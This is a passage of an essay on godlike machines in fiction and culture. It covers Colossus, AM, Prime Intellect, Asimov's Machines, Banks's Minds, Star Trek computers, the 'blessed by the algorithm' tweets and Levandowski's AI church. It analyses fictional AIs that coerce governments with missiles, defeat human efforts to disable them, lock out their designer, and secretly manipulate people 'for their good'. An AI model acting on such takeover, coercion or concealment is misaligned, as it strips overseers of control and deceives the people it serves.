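This keeps saboteurs out and makes the computer a better deterrent, because an enemy can't frighten the President into calling it off. Unfortunately, it also keeps the President from stopping the computer for any other reason.

Colossus soon reports that there is another system, a similar Soviet computer called Guardian, and wants to communicate with it. According to a summary by the publisher Hachette Australia, Forbin worries that Colossus can ask for anything at all. He agrees anyway, since contact with the enemy's computer seems to fall within Colossus's job of defending the country, and each government hopes to learn something about the other's machine. In the film, the computers start with simple multiplication and quickly reach mathematics that no human can follow. The online essay *Colossus*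 notes that the film was released a few months after ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, first linked computers.

The two governments become frightened and cut the connection. Both machines demand it back. When the governments refuse, Colossus fires a missile at a Siberian oil field and Guardian fires one at an air force base in Texas. The governments restore the link, and Colossus shoots down the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys the oil field and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers intercept both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands.

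In *Arms and Influence*, published in the same year as the novel, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking what you want by force and hurting people until they give it to you. Colossus has no army to seize a cable, so it has to use the second method. For that to work, the victims must believe that the machine will hurt them if they refuse and stop if they comply. The film establishes both in a few minutes, when one missile lands and Colossus stops the other as soon as the line is open. The strikes are also limited, which makes the threat more believable, because Colossus could destroy a town and still have people to command, but destroying the whole world would leave it with nobody.

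Giving Colossus a data link seems a small concession compared with losing a town to its missiles. Colossus then uses the same threat to enforce every later demand, and each time people are less able to resist. It taps the hotline between Washington and Moscow, puts Forbin under constant surveillance and has both nations aim their missiles at the rest of the world.

The humans try several times to regain control. In the film, Forbin secretly meets Kuprin, the designer of Guardian. The computers find out and threaten to destroy Moscow unless Kuprin is killed, so Soviet agents shoot him. Forbin then tells Colossus that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress, and Colossus allows them to be alone in bed. This is the only trick that works, but all it gives them is a chance to talk in private. Two programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program. It notices, has them executed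 and names their replacements.

Forbin's best idea is to leave the computer alone and go after its missiles. Over three years, technicians will swap the triggers for fakes during maintenance. The trouble is the number of times they have to get away with it. Suppose that there are 1,000 missiles and that the technicians have a 99.9% chance of swapping each trigger unnoticed. The chance that they swap all of them unnoticed is

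0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

If each missile's trigger has a 99% chance of being swapped undetected, the whole plan has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of success. These figures treat every swap as a separate risk, and the odds would be much better if Colossus had no way to recognise a fake trigger. Even if Colossus noticed only after 990 swaps, it would still have ten missiles and could destroy ten cities.

Colossus has been watching the whole time. In the film, it detonates two of the missiles, kills thousands more people and explains that it does not tolerate interference. In the novel, it sets off one of the sabotaged warheads and sends a Soviet missile to Los Angeles. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a comic guide to the genre, admires the brevity of its ultimatum to the world, quoting it as "Obey me and live, or disobey and die." Colossus then orders people to build a still larger computer, on Crete in the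 film and the Isle of Wight in the novel.

Jones explains how a computer with missiles can coerce governments, but not why Colossus and Guardian, which the two sides built to fight each other, cooperate so well. This is a large gap, because if the computers had stayed enemies, the governments might have used one against the other.

### What AM cannot do

Ellison's computer, AM, is much more powerful than Colossus, and it is miserable. Its name first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, then Adaptive Manipulator, then Aggressive Menace, and finally for "I am", as in "I think, therefore I am". The name also echoes the Bible, where God speaks to Moses from a burning bush and calls himself "I am". AM appears to its captives as a burning bush too, and gives them bows and arrows and a water pistol to fight a giant bird.

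For 109 years, AM has tortured the last five living people underground. It keeps them from aging, and they go for months without food, in agony, without dying. It has turned Benny, once a handsome professor, into something like a chimpanzee, and it blinds him when he tries to climb out. When Ellen and Nimdok fall into a crack in the floor, a choir of archangels brings back their mangled bodies. Both are soon walking again, though AM has left Ellen with a limp.

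The five walk to some ice caverns in search of canned food. They find the cans, but AM has given them no tool to open them. Benny goes mad and begins to eat the face of another captive, Gorrister, whose screams bring down icicles from the roof. Ted, the narrator, uses the icicles to kill Benny and Gorrister. Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted kills Ellen. AM is too slow to stop the killings and can't bring the dead back, so Ted concludes that AM "was not God".

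Oddly, AM can repair bodies mangled by an earthquake but can't revive people killed with an icicle. Ellison doesn't explain why, and Ted is a poor witness, since he insists that he is the only one still sane while complaining that the other four are all against him. But AM's next act supports his account. It turns him into a soft, slow, mouthless thing that can't hurt itself, a precaution it would not need if it could raise the dead.

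AM is also unable to free itself. In If, Ted explains that AM hates people because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it: "He could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong." It killed nearly everyone out of rage at this, but remained where it was. AM can make a bird with a head the size of a mansion, yet it can't make itself a body and leave, perhaps because any such body would only be one more thing for it to operate from underground. Either way, AM is cruel because it can do an enormous amount to people but little for itself, and it would have had nothing to avenge if it had no limits.

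### Can the machine tie its own hands?

An old puzzle is whether God could make a stone too heavy for him to lift. Whether the answer is yes or no, there would be something he couldn't do, either lift the stone or make it. Many philosophers answer with Thomas Aquinas, who held that omnipotence covers only what involves no contradiction. On that view, being unable to make the stone is no more a limit on God's power than being unable to make a square circle.

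The philosopher J. L. Mackie put the puzzle in a form that suits computers better when he asked, in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), whether an omnipotent being could make things it could not then control, or rules that would bind itself. If a computer can rewrite every line of its own program, it can add a promise never to harm anyone and delete it the next day. To make the promise binding, it would have to give up the power to change that part of itself, perhaps by putting the rule on a chip and destroying every tool that could replace the chip, and there would then be something it couldn't do.

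A computer can, without contradiction, be unlimited one day and bound the next, but it can't be both at once. People who live under such a machine face an unpleasant choice, because they can rely on its promises only if it is no longer all-powerful.

As in Mackie's case, the very powerful government that builds Colossus can't control it afterwards. This isn't a paradox, because the government was never omnipotent, and making Colossus only weakens it. Wintermute's builders keep control for a while by making it unable to know the password that would release it, but it hires people to find the password and say it.

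Whether a machine god can end itself is a separate question. Augustine thought that God's inability to die took nothing away from his power, since death happens to a being against its will. Multivac wants to die and can't do it without help, so its inability is a real limit on its power. AM scraps its own obsolete parts, and the captives walk through a valley of rusting computer banks, but Ellison never says whether it could scrap the rest. A machine's ability to end itself also matters to the people around it, since the nun in *Mrs. Davis* can bargain with the app to shut itself down only because it is able to.

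### Stronger than everyone else

A machine has absolute power if it can bring about anything logically possible, and relative power if it can get what it wants whatever its opponents do. Relative power requires far less ability. A man with the only gun in a lifeboat has it even if he can't swim.

Colossus needs only more power than its opponents, not unlimited power. It can't stop a technician from touching a missile or make a warhead out of nothing, but it stays in control as long as nobody can disarm enough of its missiles in time. The Entity, Williamson's robots and Wintermute also rely on relative power. AM seems to have absolute power over its captives' bodies, but it loses four of the five when captives briefly act faster than it does.

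A machine's relative power depends on its opponents, and it can change while the machine stays the same. Campbell's Machine becomes more powerful every time people forget how to do another job for themselves. In Jones's sequels, Colossus has acquired a cult and is omnipotent relative to human beings, but Martians who want half of the Earth's oxygen first have it disabled.

Absolute power is also difficult to write about, since nothing can go wrong for whoever has it. Brown and Asimov both end their stories within a few lines of the machine showing such power. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces a long tradition of novels about revolts against a ruling computer through Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970). These novels would be impossible if the computer could do anything.

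### The objection that thinking is not power

Someone could object that these stories overlook how little intelligence can do alone. A computer that designs a new weapon in a second must still wait for somebody to mine the metal and build the factory. If the design depends on an unknown fact about chemistry, the computer must also wait for an experiment, which can't run faster than the chemical reactions. Intelligence doesn't reliably give people power either, since the cleverest people seldom rule countries. An intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs ever better machines, would not answer the objection by itself, because it would only add more intelligence.

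The usual reply is that a computer, like a president, can act by giving instructions to others. In *Colossus*, other people and machines carry out the President's instructions, and Colossus takes over this arrangement. It has Soviet agents shoot Kuprin, for example, rather than using a missile.

Gordon R. Dickson's story "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) makes the same point with computers that have no intelligence. A man quarrels with a book club that mistakenly sent him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*. The unpaid bill passes from one computer to another until the records list him as the kidnapper of a Robert Louis Stevenson, now dead, and a court sentences him to death. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it a straightforward foul-up story. The computers have no goals of their own, and the man is in danger because clerks and officials follow the instructions on the cards.

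The reply works where people already obey the system in question. But people obey for reasons, and a machine needs to give them one before they will act for it. The President gives Colossus his authority along with the missiles, and Wintermute has money. Jones and Clarke disagree about how much a machine must be given at the start. Jones assumes it needs a whole nuclear arsenal, which a government could refuse to hand over, while Clarke assumes a telephone line is enough. The reply doesn't work for a machine that sets out to change the laws of physics, since it can't order anyone to reverse entropy.

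## The computer that means well

People obey Colossus because it will kill them if they refuse, and AM keeps its captives alive out of hatred. Other stories give machines the same power but kinder intentions, and writers disagree about the goodness of these machines more than about any other divine attribute. In July 1947 the magazine *Astounding* published Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", in which machines protect people from harm until they have nothing left to do. In June 1950 the same magazine, under the same editor, published Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines with very similar instructions secretly run the world, and the cleverest person in the story is delighted.

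A good machine could be one that obeys orders, grants wishes, protects people from harm, or wants what is good for them. Doctors face the same choice when a patient asks for sleeping pills. An obedient doctor writes the prescription. One who grants wishes gets the patient to sleep by the quickest means. A protective doctor refuses, in case the patient swallows the whole bottle, and one who wants what is good for the patient asks what is keeping him awake.

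### Orders and wishes

A machine that only obeys is no better than its orders, as the rabbi's wife found when the golem kept fetching water. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, whom Singler quotes, makes the same point about the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which "had no intention of causing trouble".

Careful wording doesn't help if the person giving the orders is the problem. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), describes "gadget worshipers", who are impatient with human subordinates and delighted to have a machine that never talks back. He suspects some of them also want to blame the machine for their decisions, and he expects the official who presses the button in the last atomic war to ease his conscience this way.

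Someone who makes a wish chooses a result but leaves the means to whoever grants it. Wiener had already warned about the genie in the bottle in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), but his best example is W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". An old soldier shows a couple a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. A man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that a machine has killed him and that the company is offering them £200. The couple then wish their son back. When they hear knocking in the dark, they realise what is probably at the door and use the last wish to send it away.

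Wiener thinks learning machines will be as literal as the monkey's paw, which "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". If generals train a machine on a war game and define victory without requiring their own side to survive, it may win by exterminating both sides. People usually get what they want in stages, and can turn back when a stage goes wrong. They lose that chance if they can't inspect the machine until it has finished. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first self-regulating car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. He also says a failsafe device, which makes a machine break down harmlessly, works only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

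A much cleverer machine than Wiener's would surely know that the couple wanted their son alive. But knowing this may not be enough to save him, because a machine that grants wishes safely also has to care about people and what they mean.

### Safe from everything

In "With Folded Hands", Underhill sells household robots in a small town. A rival opens a shop staffed by sleek black humanoids, which offer their services free and follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". When obeying people conflicts with guarding them, the humanoids guard them. They don't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain knives and hot stoves. They take away her novels because the stories are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. His daughter gives up the violin on her own, because the humanoids play so much better.

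Nearly everything people do carries some risk. A swimmer weighs the danger of drowning against the pleasure of swimming, but the humanoids have instructions about harm and none about that pleasure. If they count only the danger, they will conclude that people are better off sitting down all their lives.

The humanoids also count unhappiness as harm. They treat it with a drug and, if that fails, with brain surgery. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. He built them after another of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he protected their central brain from tampering so that nobody could use them as weapons. Now he can't change them either. He and Underhill try to stop them by aiming a beam at the brain from many light years away, but the attempt fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and believes that he only imagined inventing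 them.

Underhill then tells the humanoids that he is happy too. He has little choice, because they treat any complaint as a symptom of illness. This policy gives everyone a reason to lie, so the humanoids will hear only that it is working.

### Twenty thousand tons of steel

"The Evitable Conflict" is set in 2052, when four great Machines plan the world's economy. There has been no war or serious unemployment for years, but small things are going wrong. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement of powerful people who dislike the Machines, and he wants to ban the Society.

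Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, tells Byerley not to bother. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, and the First forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Calvin has worked out that the Machines now apply it to humanity as a whole. They expect some managers to disobey their instructions, and they adjust the instructions to compensate. The Machines' errors are deliberate, and just large enough to cost members of the Society their influence. The Machines will not admit this, because knowing it would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds the arrangement horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

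Her best argument is that people have never controlled their future. Economic forces and the fortunes of war used to decide it, and nobody understood those either. If she is right, people have lost only the illusion of control, and their future is now decided by something that means them well.

Calvin can't check whether she is right, because a faulty Machine would also make unexplained errors and a tyrannical one would also get rid of its opponents first. She trusts the Machines because she trusts the First Law, although she has just discovered that they rewrote it. She also accepts on everyone's behalf that a few people should lose their careers for the general good, which the original First Law would have forbidden.

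The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Asimov as consistently favourable to a society run by machines from this story onwards.

### Prime Intellect saves a life

In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and put online in 2002, a computer that can rearrange matter is bound by Asimov's Laws. Its designer, Lawrence, is proud of how well they work. After a gunman fires at Lawrence in a television studio, the computer refuses to appear beside him in public again. The Second Law requires it to obey him, but the First, which requires it to protect humans from harm, takes priority. Lawrence is annoyed and rather touched.

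Then Prime Intellect discovers how to move objects by altering the space they occupy, and Lawrence hurries to add rules. It accepts his rules against altering people without their permission and reading their minds. But it refuses a rule against using technology on anyone's surroundings without permission, because that rule already conflicts with the First Law. Lawrence remembers that there is a hospital less than two kilometres away.

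Caroline Hubert, who is 106, is dying in the hospital of a morphine overdose. A nurse has been stealing her painkillers for years, so she has none of the tolerance recorded in her chart. Prime Intellect has never met a seriously ill person. It squeezes her heart from a distance, compares her body with a nurse's and removes the morphine one molecule at a time, not realising that this brings back her pain. It also removes her tumours. But she is still frail, and it can't watch her and study medicine at once, so it makes itself more processors out of rejected silicon.

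Every step the computer takes is kind, and it begins to grow beyond anyone's control because it is trying to keep one old woman alive. Lawrence could still go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, with a fair chance of stopping it, but he can't bring himself to kill something he loves. Soon it locks him out of its program. Later, in what the novel calls the Change, it moves everyone into a world it runs, where nobody can die for good.

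Nearly six hundred years afterwards, Williams has Lawrence on an artificial island, watching numbers he can't alter. For any possible act the computer calculates

action potential = harm from acting ÷ harm from not acting,

and when the result falls below 1, it has to act. It has shut down some four hundred worlds of alien life because the aliens might one day do to people what people have done to them. Suppose they had one chance in a million of killing ten billion people. The expected loss would be 10,000 lives, which doesn't seem enough to justify closing four hundred worlds. But Lawrence defined "human" so as to leave out aliens, and against nothing at all, 10,000 is decisive.

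Most people are glad to be rid of pain and death. Caroline, now young and healthy, is one of the Death Jockeys, who seek out lethal experiences under contracts that stop the computer from rescuing them if they change their minds. It brings them back after they die. Other people stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains for ever and do nothing else. Prime Intellect isn't sure whether these people still count as human. When Caroline reaches the island and learns of its doubts, she uses them to argue for undoing the Change.

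| What happens | Action potential for undoing the Change |
|---|---|
| Before Caroline drives the nurse who stole her drugs insane | 37 |
| Afterwards | about 12 |
| When Caroline asks to see the figure | 4.6 |
| She says she is no longer human, since humans need something to fight | 3.8 |
| She says that for some, including the nurse, it is too late to go back | 3.2 |
| She says more people will fall into the same trap | 2.8 |
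| She says everybody will, eventually | 1.4 |
| She concludes that the Change causes more death than it prevents | 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks for stimulation of his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

At 0.999 the island disappears. The two of them wake in an empty world, apparently mortal again.

Caroline's "eventually" could be a very long time. If each person has a fixed chance *p* of falling into the trap each year, and nobody gets out, the share still free after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero. But if the chance is one in a million, half of them are still free after about 693,000 years, and many people would accept that risk. The chance might also fall as people learned to avoid the trap, and then some could stay free for ever.

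She doesn't ask anyone else, either. Two people bring down a world whose human inhabitants outnumber those of the four hundred alien worlds by persuading a computer that a kind of happiness is a kind of death. They mean well, but this is at least as high-handed as anything the computer did to her.

The author, Williams, doesn't blame the machine much. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he says that it has no real ethical system, only rules about what people want at the moment, and that Lawrence doesn't have much of one either. He also suggests that the computer may not have broken down at the end, and that the empty world may be its latest attempt to make people happy, now that it has learned not to rely on what they think they need. If so, it has gone from protecting people to deciding what is good for them, and like Asimov's Machines it hasn't told them.

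### The Minds of the Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, make the fullest case for trusting such machines. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds of a civilisation that has no money and hardly any laws. Its people live for centuries and don't have to work.

Unlike the humanoids, the Minds let people hurt themselves. In *Look to Windward* (2000), people go rafting on lava, and some of them have chosen not to keep a backup copy of their minds, so an accident would kill them for good. The Minds could read human thoughts but consider it disgraceful. In *Excession* (1996), the other ships shun a ship whose Mind does it and give it an obscene nickname. People can vote and can leave the Culture. When it went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, those who opposed the war broke away.

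There are also many Minds, with different opinions of one another. Singler reports that Reed sees a similar arrangement, "AI henotheism", as a remedy for the fear of a malevolent AI. In it, an AI lives in a community with other AIs and humans. A Mind that turned cruel would face opposition from the other Minds, whereas nobody can correct Prime Intellect.

Banks shows that the Minds can be dishonest. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored games champion cheats with the help of a small robot, which then blackmails him into a mission against a brutal empire. The last page reveals that the same robot has accompanied him throughout in disguise. The Culture's agents have used him to bring the empire down. Most readers forgive them because the empire deserved it, and Calvin asks Byerley to do more or less the same.

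A weakness of the case that no plot could fix is that the Minds are good because Banks says so. A citizen of the Culture cannot check this any better than Calvin could. But citizens can leave, so if the Minds were slightly wrong about what is good for people, those who noticed could live elsewhere.

### Why a good machine might let people suffer

Mackie's *Evil and Omnipotence* is mostly about the problem of evil, which is older than the problem of self-binding rules. A wholly good being would eliminate as much evil as it could, and an omnipotent being could eliminate all of it. Evil exists, so it seems that no being is both wholly good and omnipotent. Believers have offered several replies, and the machines in these stories illustrate most of them.

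One reply is that God's power has limits. Wiener leaned toward this view, and called omnipotence a loose way of asserting very great power. A second is that some evils serve a greater good, like the lost jobs in "The Evitable Conflict". A third is that people grow by facing difficulty, which is why Campbell's Machine abandons them. A fourth is that God can make up for suffering afterwards. In 1994, the year Williams wrote his novel, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a godlike machine at the end of time would bring back every creature that ever lived. Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* calls the result a "blissful cyber-paradise".

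The most popular reply is that God allows suffering because he values freedom. Mackie answered that God could have made people who always freely chose to do right. A computer can't be blamed for not making such people, because people existed long before it and it has to take them as they are. It therefore has a better claim to the excuse than God has, but only for the suffering that people choose to inflict, and not for illnesses like Caroline's cancer, which nobody's freedom required.

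Would preventing all suffering destroy freedom? In the 1960s the theologian John Hick imagined a world where nobody could get hurt, and a murderer's knife would turn to paper. He thought that people there would have no use for courage or kindness. Similarly, in Williams's novel, an official fires a revolver at Lawrence and the gun vanishes from his hand. The official can no longer kill, but he is still free to try, whereas Underhill can't choose to boil an egg.

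Prime Intellect leaves people most of their choices, while the humanoids take them away. Prime Intellect does almost anything people ask as long as it can repair the damage, so it removes the consequences of what they choose. Preventing suffering doesn't require taking away people's choices, unless the machine refuses to let them consent to any risk.

Hick may also have underestimated how much trouble people will go to voluntarily. Lawrence tries to keep visitors away by making them cross a dangerous planet first. Four or five people a day accept the challenge for nearly two hundred years, roughly 300,000 in all, and only eight arrive in the ship he has left for them to repair. Five of the eight congratulate him on an excellent puzzle and go home. Caroline builds a canoe instead and spends 186 days at sea.

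### What people are afraid of losing

The people in these stories fear having no say in their lives and no purpose. None of them fears that the kind machine will kill them. Underhill will probably live to a great age, and Caroline complains that she can't die. Lack of control and lack of purpose are separate fears, since Caroline can do almost anything she likes and is miserable, while Byerley has an important job and has just found out that his decisions hardly matter.

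Wiener compared the loss of purpose to weightlessness. Muscles and bones are used to gravity, so an astronaut without it needs handles to cling to. He thought hunger had likewise given people direction, and that without it they would face waste and purposelessness. The Marginalian (2019) quotes him insisting that the future would be "not a comfortable hammock".

Williams reached a similar view in casinos. He knew card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. Making the first million had been an adventure, but by the second it was a grind. He thinks people enjoy solving problems because doing so changes them, and that a machine that solves everything leaves them as they were.

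Those who would accept the bargain can answer that purpose is easier to create than health. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued that people with no needs left would spend their lives playing games. He worried that some of them would feel their lives were worthless if they knew they were only playing. Many probably would not mind. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but people still study openings and worry about their ratings, and Underhill's daughter could have kept playing the violin in the same way.

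They can also point out that the bargain looks different to people who are ill. When Prime Intellect found Caroline in a hospital with four hundred beds, tumours made up nearly a tenth of her body weight. She argues that life needs something to fight, but she does so after six centuries of good health.

In Asimov's "The Life and Times of MULTIVAC", which the New York Times commissioned in 1975, a man tricks the computer that looks after humanity, disables it and tells his friends that they are free. They stare at him, and he asks whether this isn't what they wanted. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the story a satire on revolts of this kind.

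## People who worship or obey a machine

The friends who stare at the man who disabled MULTIVAC have no idea how to run the world without it, but they don't think it was a god. They depend on the machine, which is different from obeying or worshipping it, though people in stories often do all three.

People who worship a machine treat it as deserving devotion, so they praise it, thank it or pray to it. A motorist who pats the dashboard when an old car starts makes a gesture of worship, but may feel no devotion to the car. People who obey a machine do things because it tells them to, like a driver who follows her satnav into a river although she could have used a map. People who depend on a machine would be badly off if it stopped, like a man with a pacemaker, which never gives him an order.

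The characters in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" depend on the Machine, obey it and pray to it, but they die only because they depend on it. In D. F. Jones's first novel, *Colossus*, people obey the computer but hate it.

People who depend on a machine will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, and people who obey it will act against their neighbours when it orders them to. People who worship it may protect it and act against their neighbours without being told to.

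### Landru and Vaal

The television series *Star Trek* told two versions of this story in 1967. In "The Return of the Archons", Captain Kirk's crew land on a planet where everybody is placid and polite, except during a festival when they riot all night. The episode never explains the riots. The people serve Landru, who appears to them as a glowing figure in a robe. His robed Lawgivers take anyone who resists to a chamber that makes them as placid as the rest. When Kirk tells the Lawgivers that he isn't coming with them, they don't know what to do, because nobody has ever refused before.

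Landru was a man who wanted to end his planet's wars. Six thousand years before Kirk arrives, he built a computer, gave it his knowledge and told it to look after the good of "the Body", meaning society as a whole. Kirk argues that a society without creativity is dying, so the computer is causing the harm it was built to prevent. The computer accepts this and destroys itself. Kirk's argument works because the computer is the most obedient member of its own society and still follows Landru's instructions.

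In "The Apple", villagers who never age or have children serve Vaal, an underground machine whose entrance is a huge stone head. Vaal controls the weather and keeps fruit on the trees. In return, the villagers feed it fuel whenever it calls. Vaal kills one of Kirk's men with lightning, then orders the villagers to kill the rest. They have never killed anyone and don't know how, so their leader, Akuta, demonstrates with a club. Another of Kirk's men dies in the attack.

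Vaal and the villagers depend on each other. Kirk's crew shut the villagers in a hut so that they can't feed Vaal, and the ship fires on it until it has used up its reserves. When Kirk then congratulates the villagers on their freedom, Akuta points out that Vaal made the rain fall. Kirk's first officer, Spock, had already objected that the villagers were healthy and happy, and nobody in the episode really answers him.

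Both machines are borderline gods, since visitors destroy each of them within a single episode. But the inhabitants cannot overrule them, in large part because of their own neighbours.

### Demanding worship and attracting it

Unlike most machines in these stories, the ship's computer in Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* demands worship, and it is hard to see why. The living human brains that were supposed to run the ship have failed, and the crew must build a conscious computer to replace them or die in space. Once conscious, the computer takes the crew straight to their destination and gives them a habitable planet. It then seriously demands that they decide how they will "WorShip" it (the spelling is Herbert's pun).

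The crew depend on the ship completely and would be foolish to disobey it. It could no doubt make them kneel, but it can't force them to worship sincerely, which may be why it lets them decide how to worship it. In *The Jesus Incident* (1979), a sequel that Herbert wrote with Bill Ransom, people are still trying to work out what would satisfy the ship.

Colossus is more patient. At the end of the 1970 film, it tells Forbin that people will come to regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love", and Forbin answers "never". In Jones's *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a growing Sect worships the computer as a god, while a secret Fellowship, which includes Forbin's wife, plots against it.

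A ruler has good reasons to prefer worshippers. Colossus has to watch people who obey out of fear, because they stop when they think nobody is looking. Sincere believers obey without being watched and will keep an eye on the others as well. Even so, the worshippers in the Sect can't save Colossus, because its opponents in the Fellowship find allies on Mars.

The Entity needs its believers more than Colossus does, because it can imitate any voice on a radio but cannot act physically. In *The Final Reckoning* it has a doomsday cult whose members welcome the destruction it is planning. Some of them work in the armed forces and the government, and their access is more useful to the Entity than a large following would be. One attacks Hunt aboard an American submarine, and another tries to assassinate the President in her command centre.

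### The god that came from a chicken restaurant

The app in *Mrs. Davis* relies on crowds of users. It rewards those who run its errands best with virtual wings, which other users can see through their phones. Some people want the wings so badly that they agree to die on a set date in exchange. Many users regard the app as a loving presence. It admits to Simone, the nun who wants it gone, that it tells users what they want to hear because the truth doesn't hold their attention.

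In the series *Mrs. Davis*, the app has asked Simone to find the Holy Grail, and nobody knows why. Late in the series she meets Joy, the programmer who wrote it, and learns that it was designed for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American chicken wing chain. The company turned it down, and Joy released it anyway. The app's angelic wings were originally a reference to chicken wings, and the quest comes from a phrase that called complete customer satisfaction the company's holy grail.

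In the story, a whole religion has grown out of a line of marketing that a computer took literally, which is a good joke about scripture. Discovering this destroys the belief that somebody wise must have intended it all, but the app remains just as powerful. People obey it because millions of others do and because it has been kind to them, and neither reason depends on where the code came from.

### Blessed by the algorithm

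Outside fiction, the best-documented talk of machines as gods is mostly about work and music recommendations. Singler searched Twitter for the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" and found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019, or about three a month on a site with hundreds of millions of tweets a day. She read and sorted them all by hand.

| Type of tweet | Typical subject | Number |
|---|---|---|
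| Success or failure of a post | A video reaches 10,000 views | 31 |
| Recommendations | Spotify picks the right songs | 19 |
| Luck in app-based work | A driver gets a good day's fares | 33 |
| General | The writer feels blessed and doesn't say why | 54 |
| Openly religious wording | Altars, daily prayers, thanks to the simulation | 15 |
| Negative | The algorithm has ignored the writer | 7 |
| Science fiction | The computer that takes over in the film *I, Robot* | 3 |
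| More than one type | | 19 |

If the mixed tweets count too, 26 of the 181, or about one in seven, had religious wording beyond the phrase itself. Only seven tweets in the same period used "cursed by the algorithm".

Much of the traffic came from a single remark that Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, reported in March 2018. A driver for the taxi app Lyft had told Coleman that he'd had a great day because the algorithm had blessed him. Coleman had an eerie feeling that this could become a common way to describe a day, but the tweets don't suggest that it did.

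Like Reed, Singler thinks people talk this way partly because they can't inspect the software. Lyft drivers swap theories about how Lyft's software assigns jobs. Reed also asked how anyone could influence a god, and Singler finds most of the traditional answers in the tweets. Users say that you need money, luck, prayer or virtue. One suspects a successful YouTuber of making a deal with the devil.

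Singler accepts that many of the tweets are parody or metaphor, but argues that jokes and metaphors can shape how people think, and that a new religion can grow out of them. Someone who hopes that "the algorithm gods" will favour tonight's video probably doesn't literally believe in them, but if enough people repeat such a joke online, later arrivals find what looks like a tradition and can join it in earnest. Singler draws on her earlier work on Jediism, which takes its name from the knights in *Star Wars*. In the 2001 census about 390,000 people in England and Wales gave their religion as Jedi, many of them for fun, and a small number of people now practise it seriously.

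The census count of Jedi had fallen by more than half ten years later, which is also a reason not to make too much of this. Singler has shown that a joke can turn into a belief, but not that this one has, and she says that tracing the tweets' effect would take a much larger offline study.

The driver's joke also distracts from the more important fact that he obeys Lyft's software and depends on it. He almost certainly doesn't worship it, but he goes where it sends him and needs it to pay his rent. Many other people also obey and depend on it without ever having called it a god.

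### A church without a visible congregation

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI*, citing an interview in Wired, reports that documents filed with the American tax authorities gave the church's purpose as the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence".

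Levandowski was later sentenced to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google, and President Trump pardoned him. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that "a couple thousand people" were joining him. Gizmodo described his new message as "a little less mystical".

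The figure of a couple of thousand people comes from Levandowski himself. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* asked who these people were and where to find them, and found little online apart from legal filings and press coverage. Even if he counted correctly, his group is about the size of one large American church, and journalists have given it far more attention than most.

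When he revived the church, Levandowski spoke of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything, and maybe help us". He expressed doubt only about their goodness. His followers have nothing to obey yet because the god they expect doesn't exist.

The Turing Church is a small movement of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Singler quotes one of its founders, Giulio Prisco, who expects people to find gods among the stars, build gods, become gods and raise the dead. Mitchell Howe, who shared these hopes, rejected the word "god" in 2002 for the "Sysop", a hypothetical AI that would run the world as a systems operator runs a network. He said it wouldn't expect worship and would take orders from mortals.

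### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko described a much less agreeable machine on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. Roko supposed that a superintelligence would one day prevent enormous suffering, and could prevent more of it the sooner people built it. The machine might therefore decide to punish everyone who knew it was possible and didn't give all they could to help, because the fear of punishment would have made them work harder. People who had never heard the argument would be safe, so explaining it to them would put them in danger. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

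A threat from the future sounds absurd, and Roko needed an unusual decision theory to make it work. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each. If both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so standard decision theory recommends it, and two players who follow that theory get $1 each.

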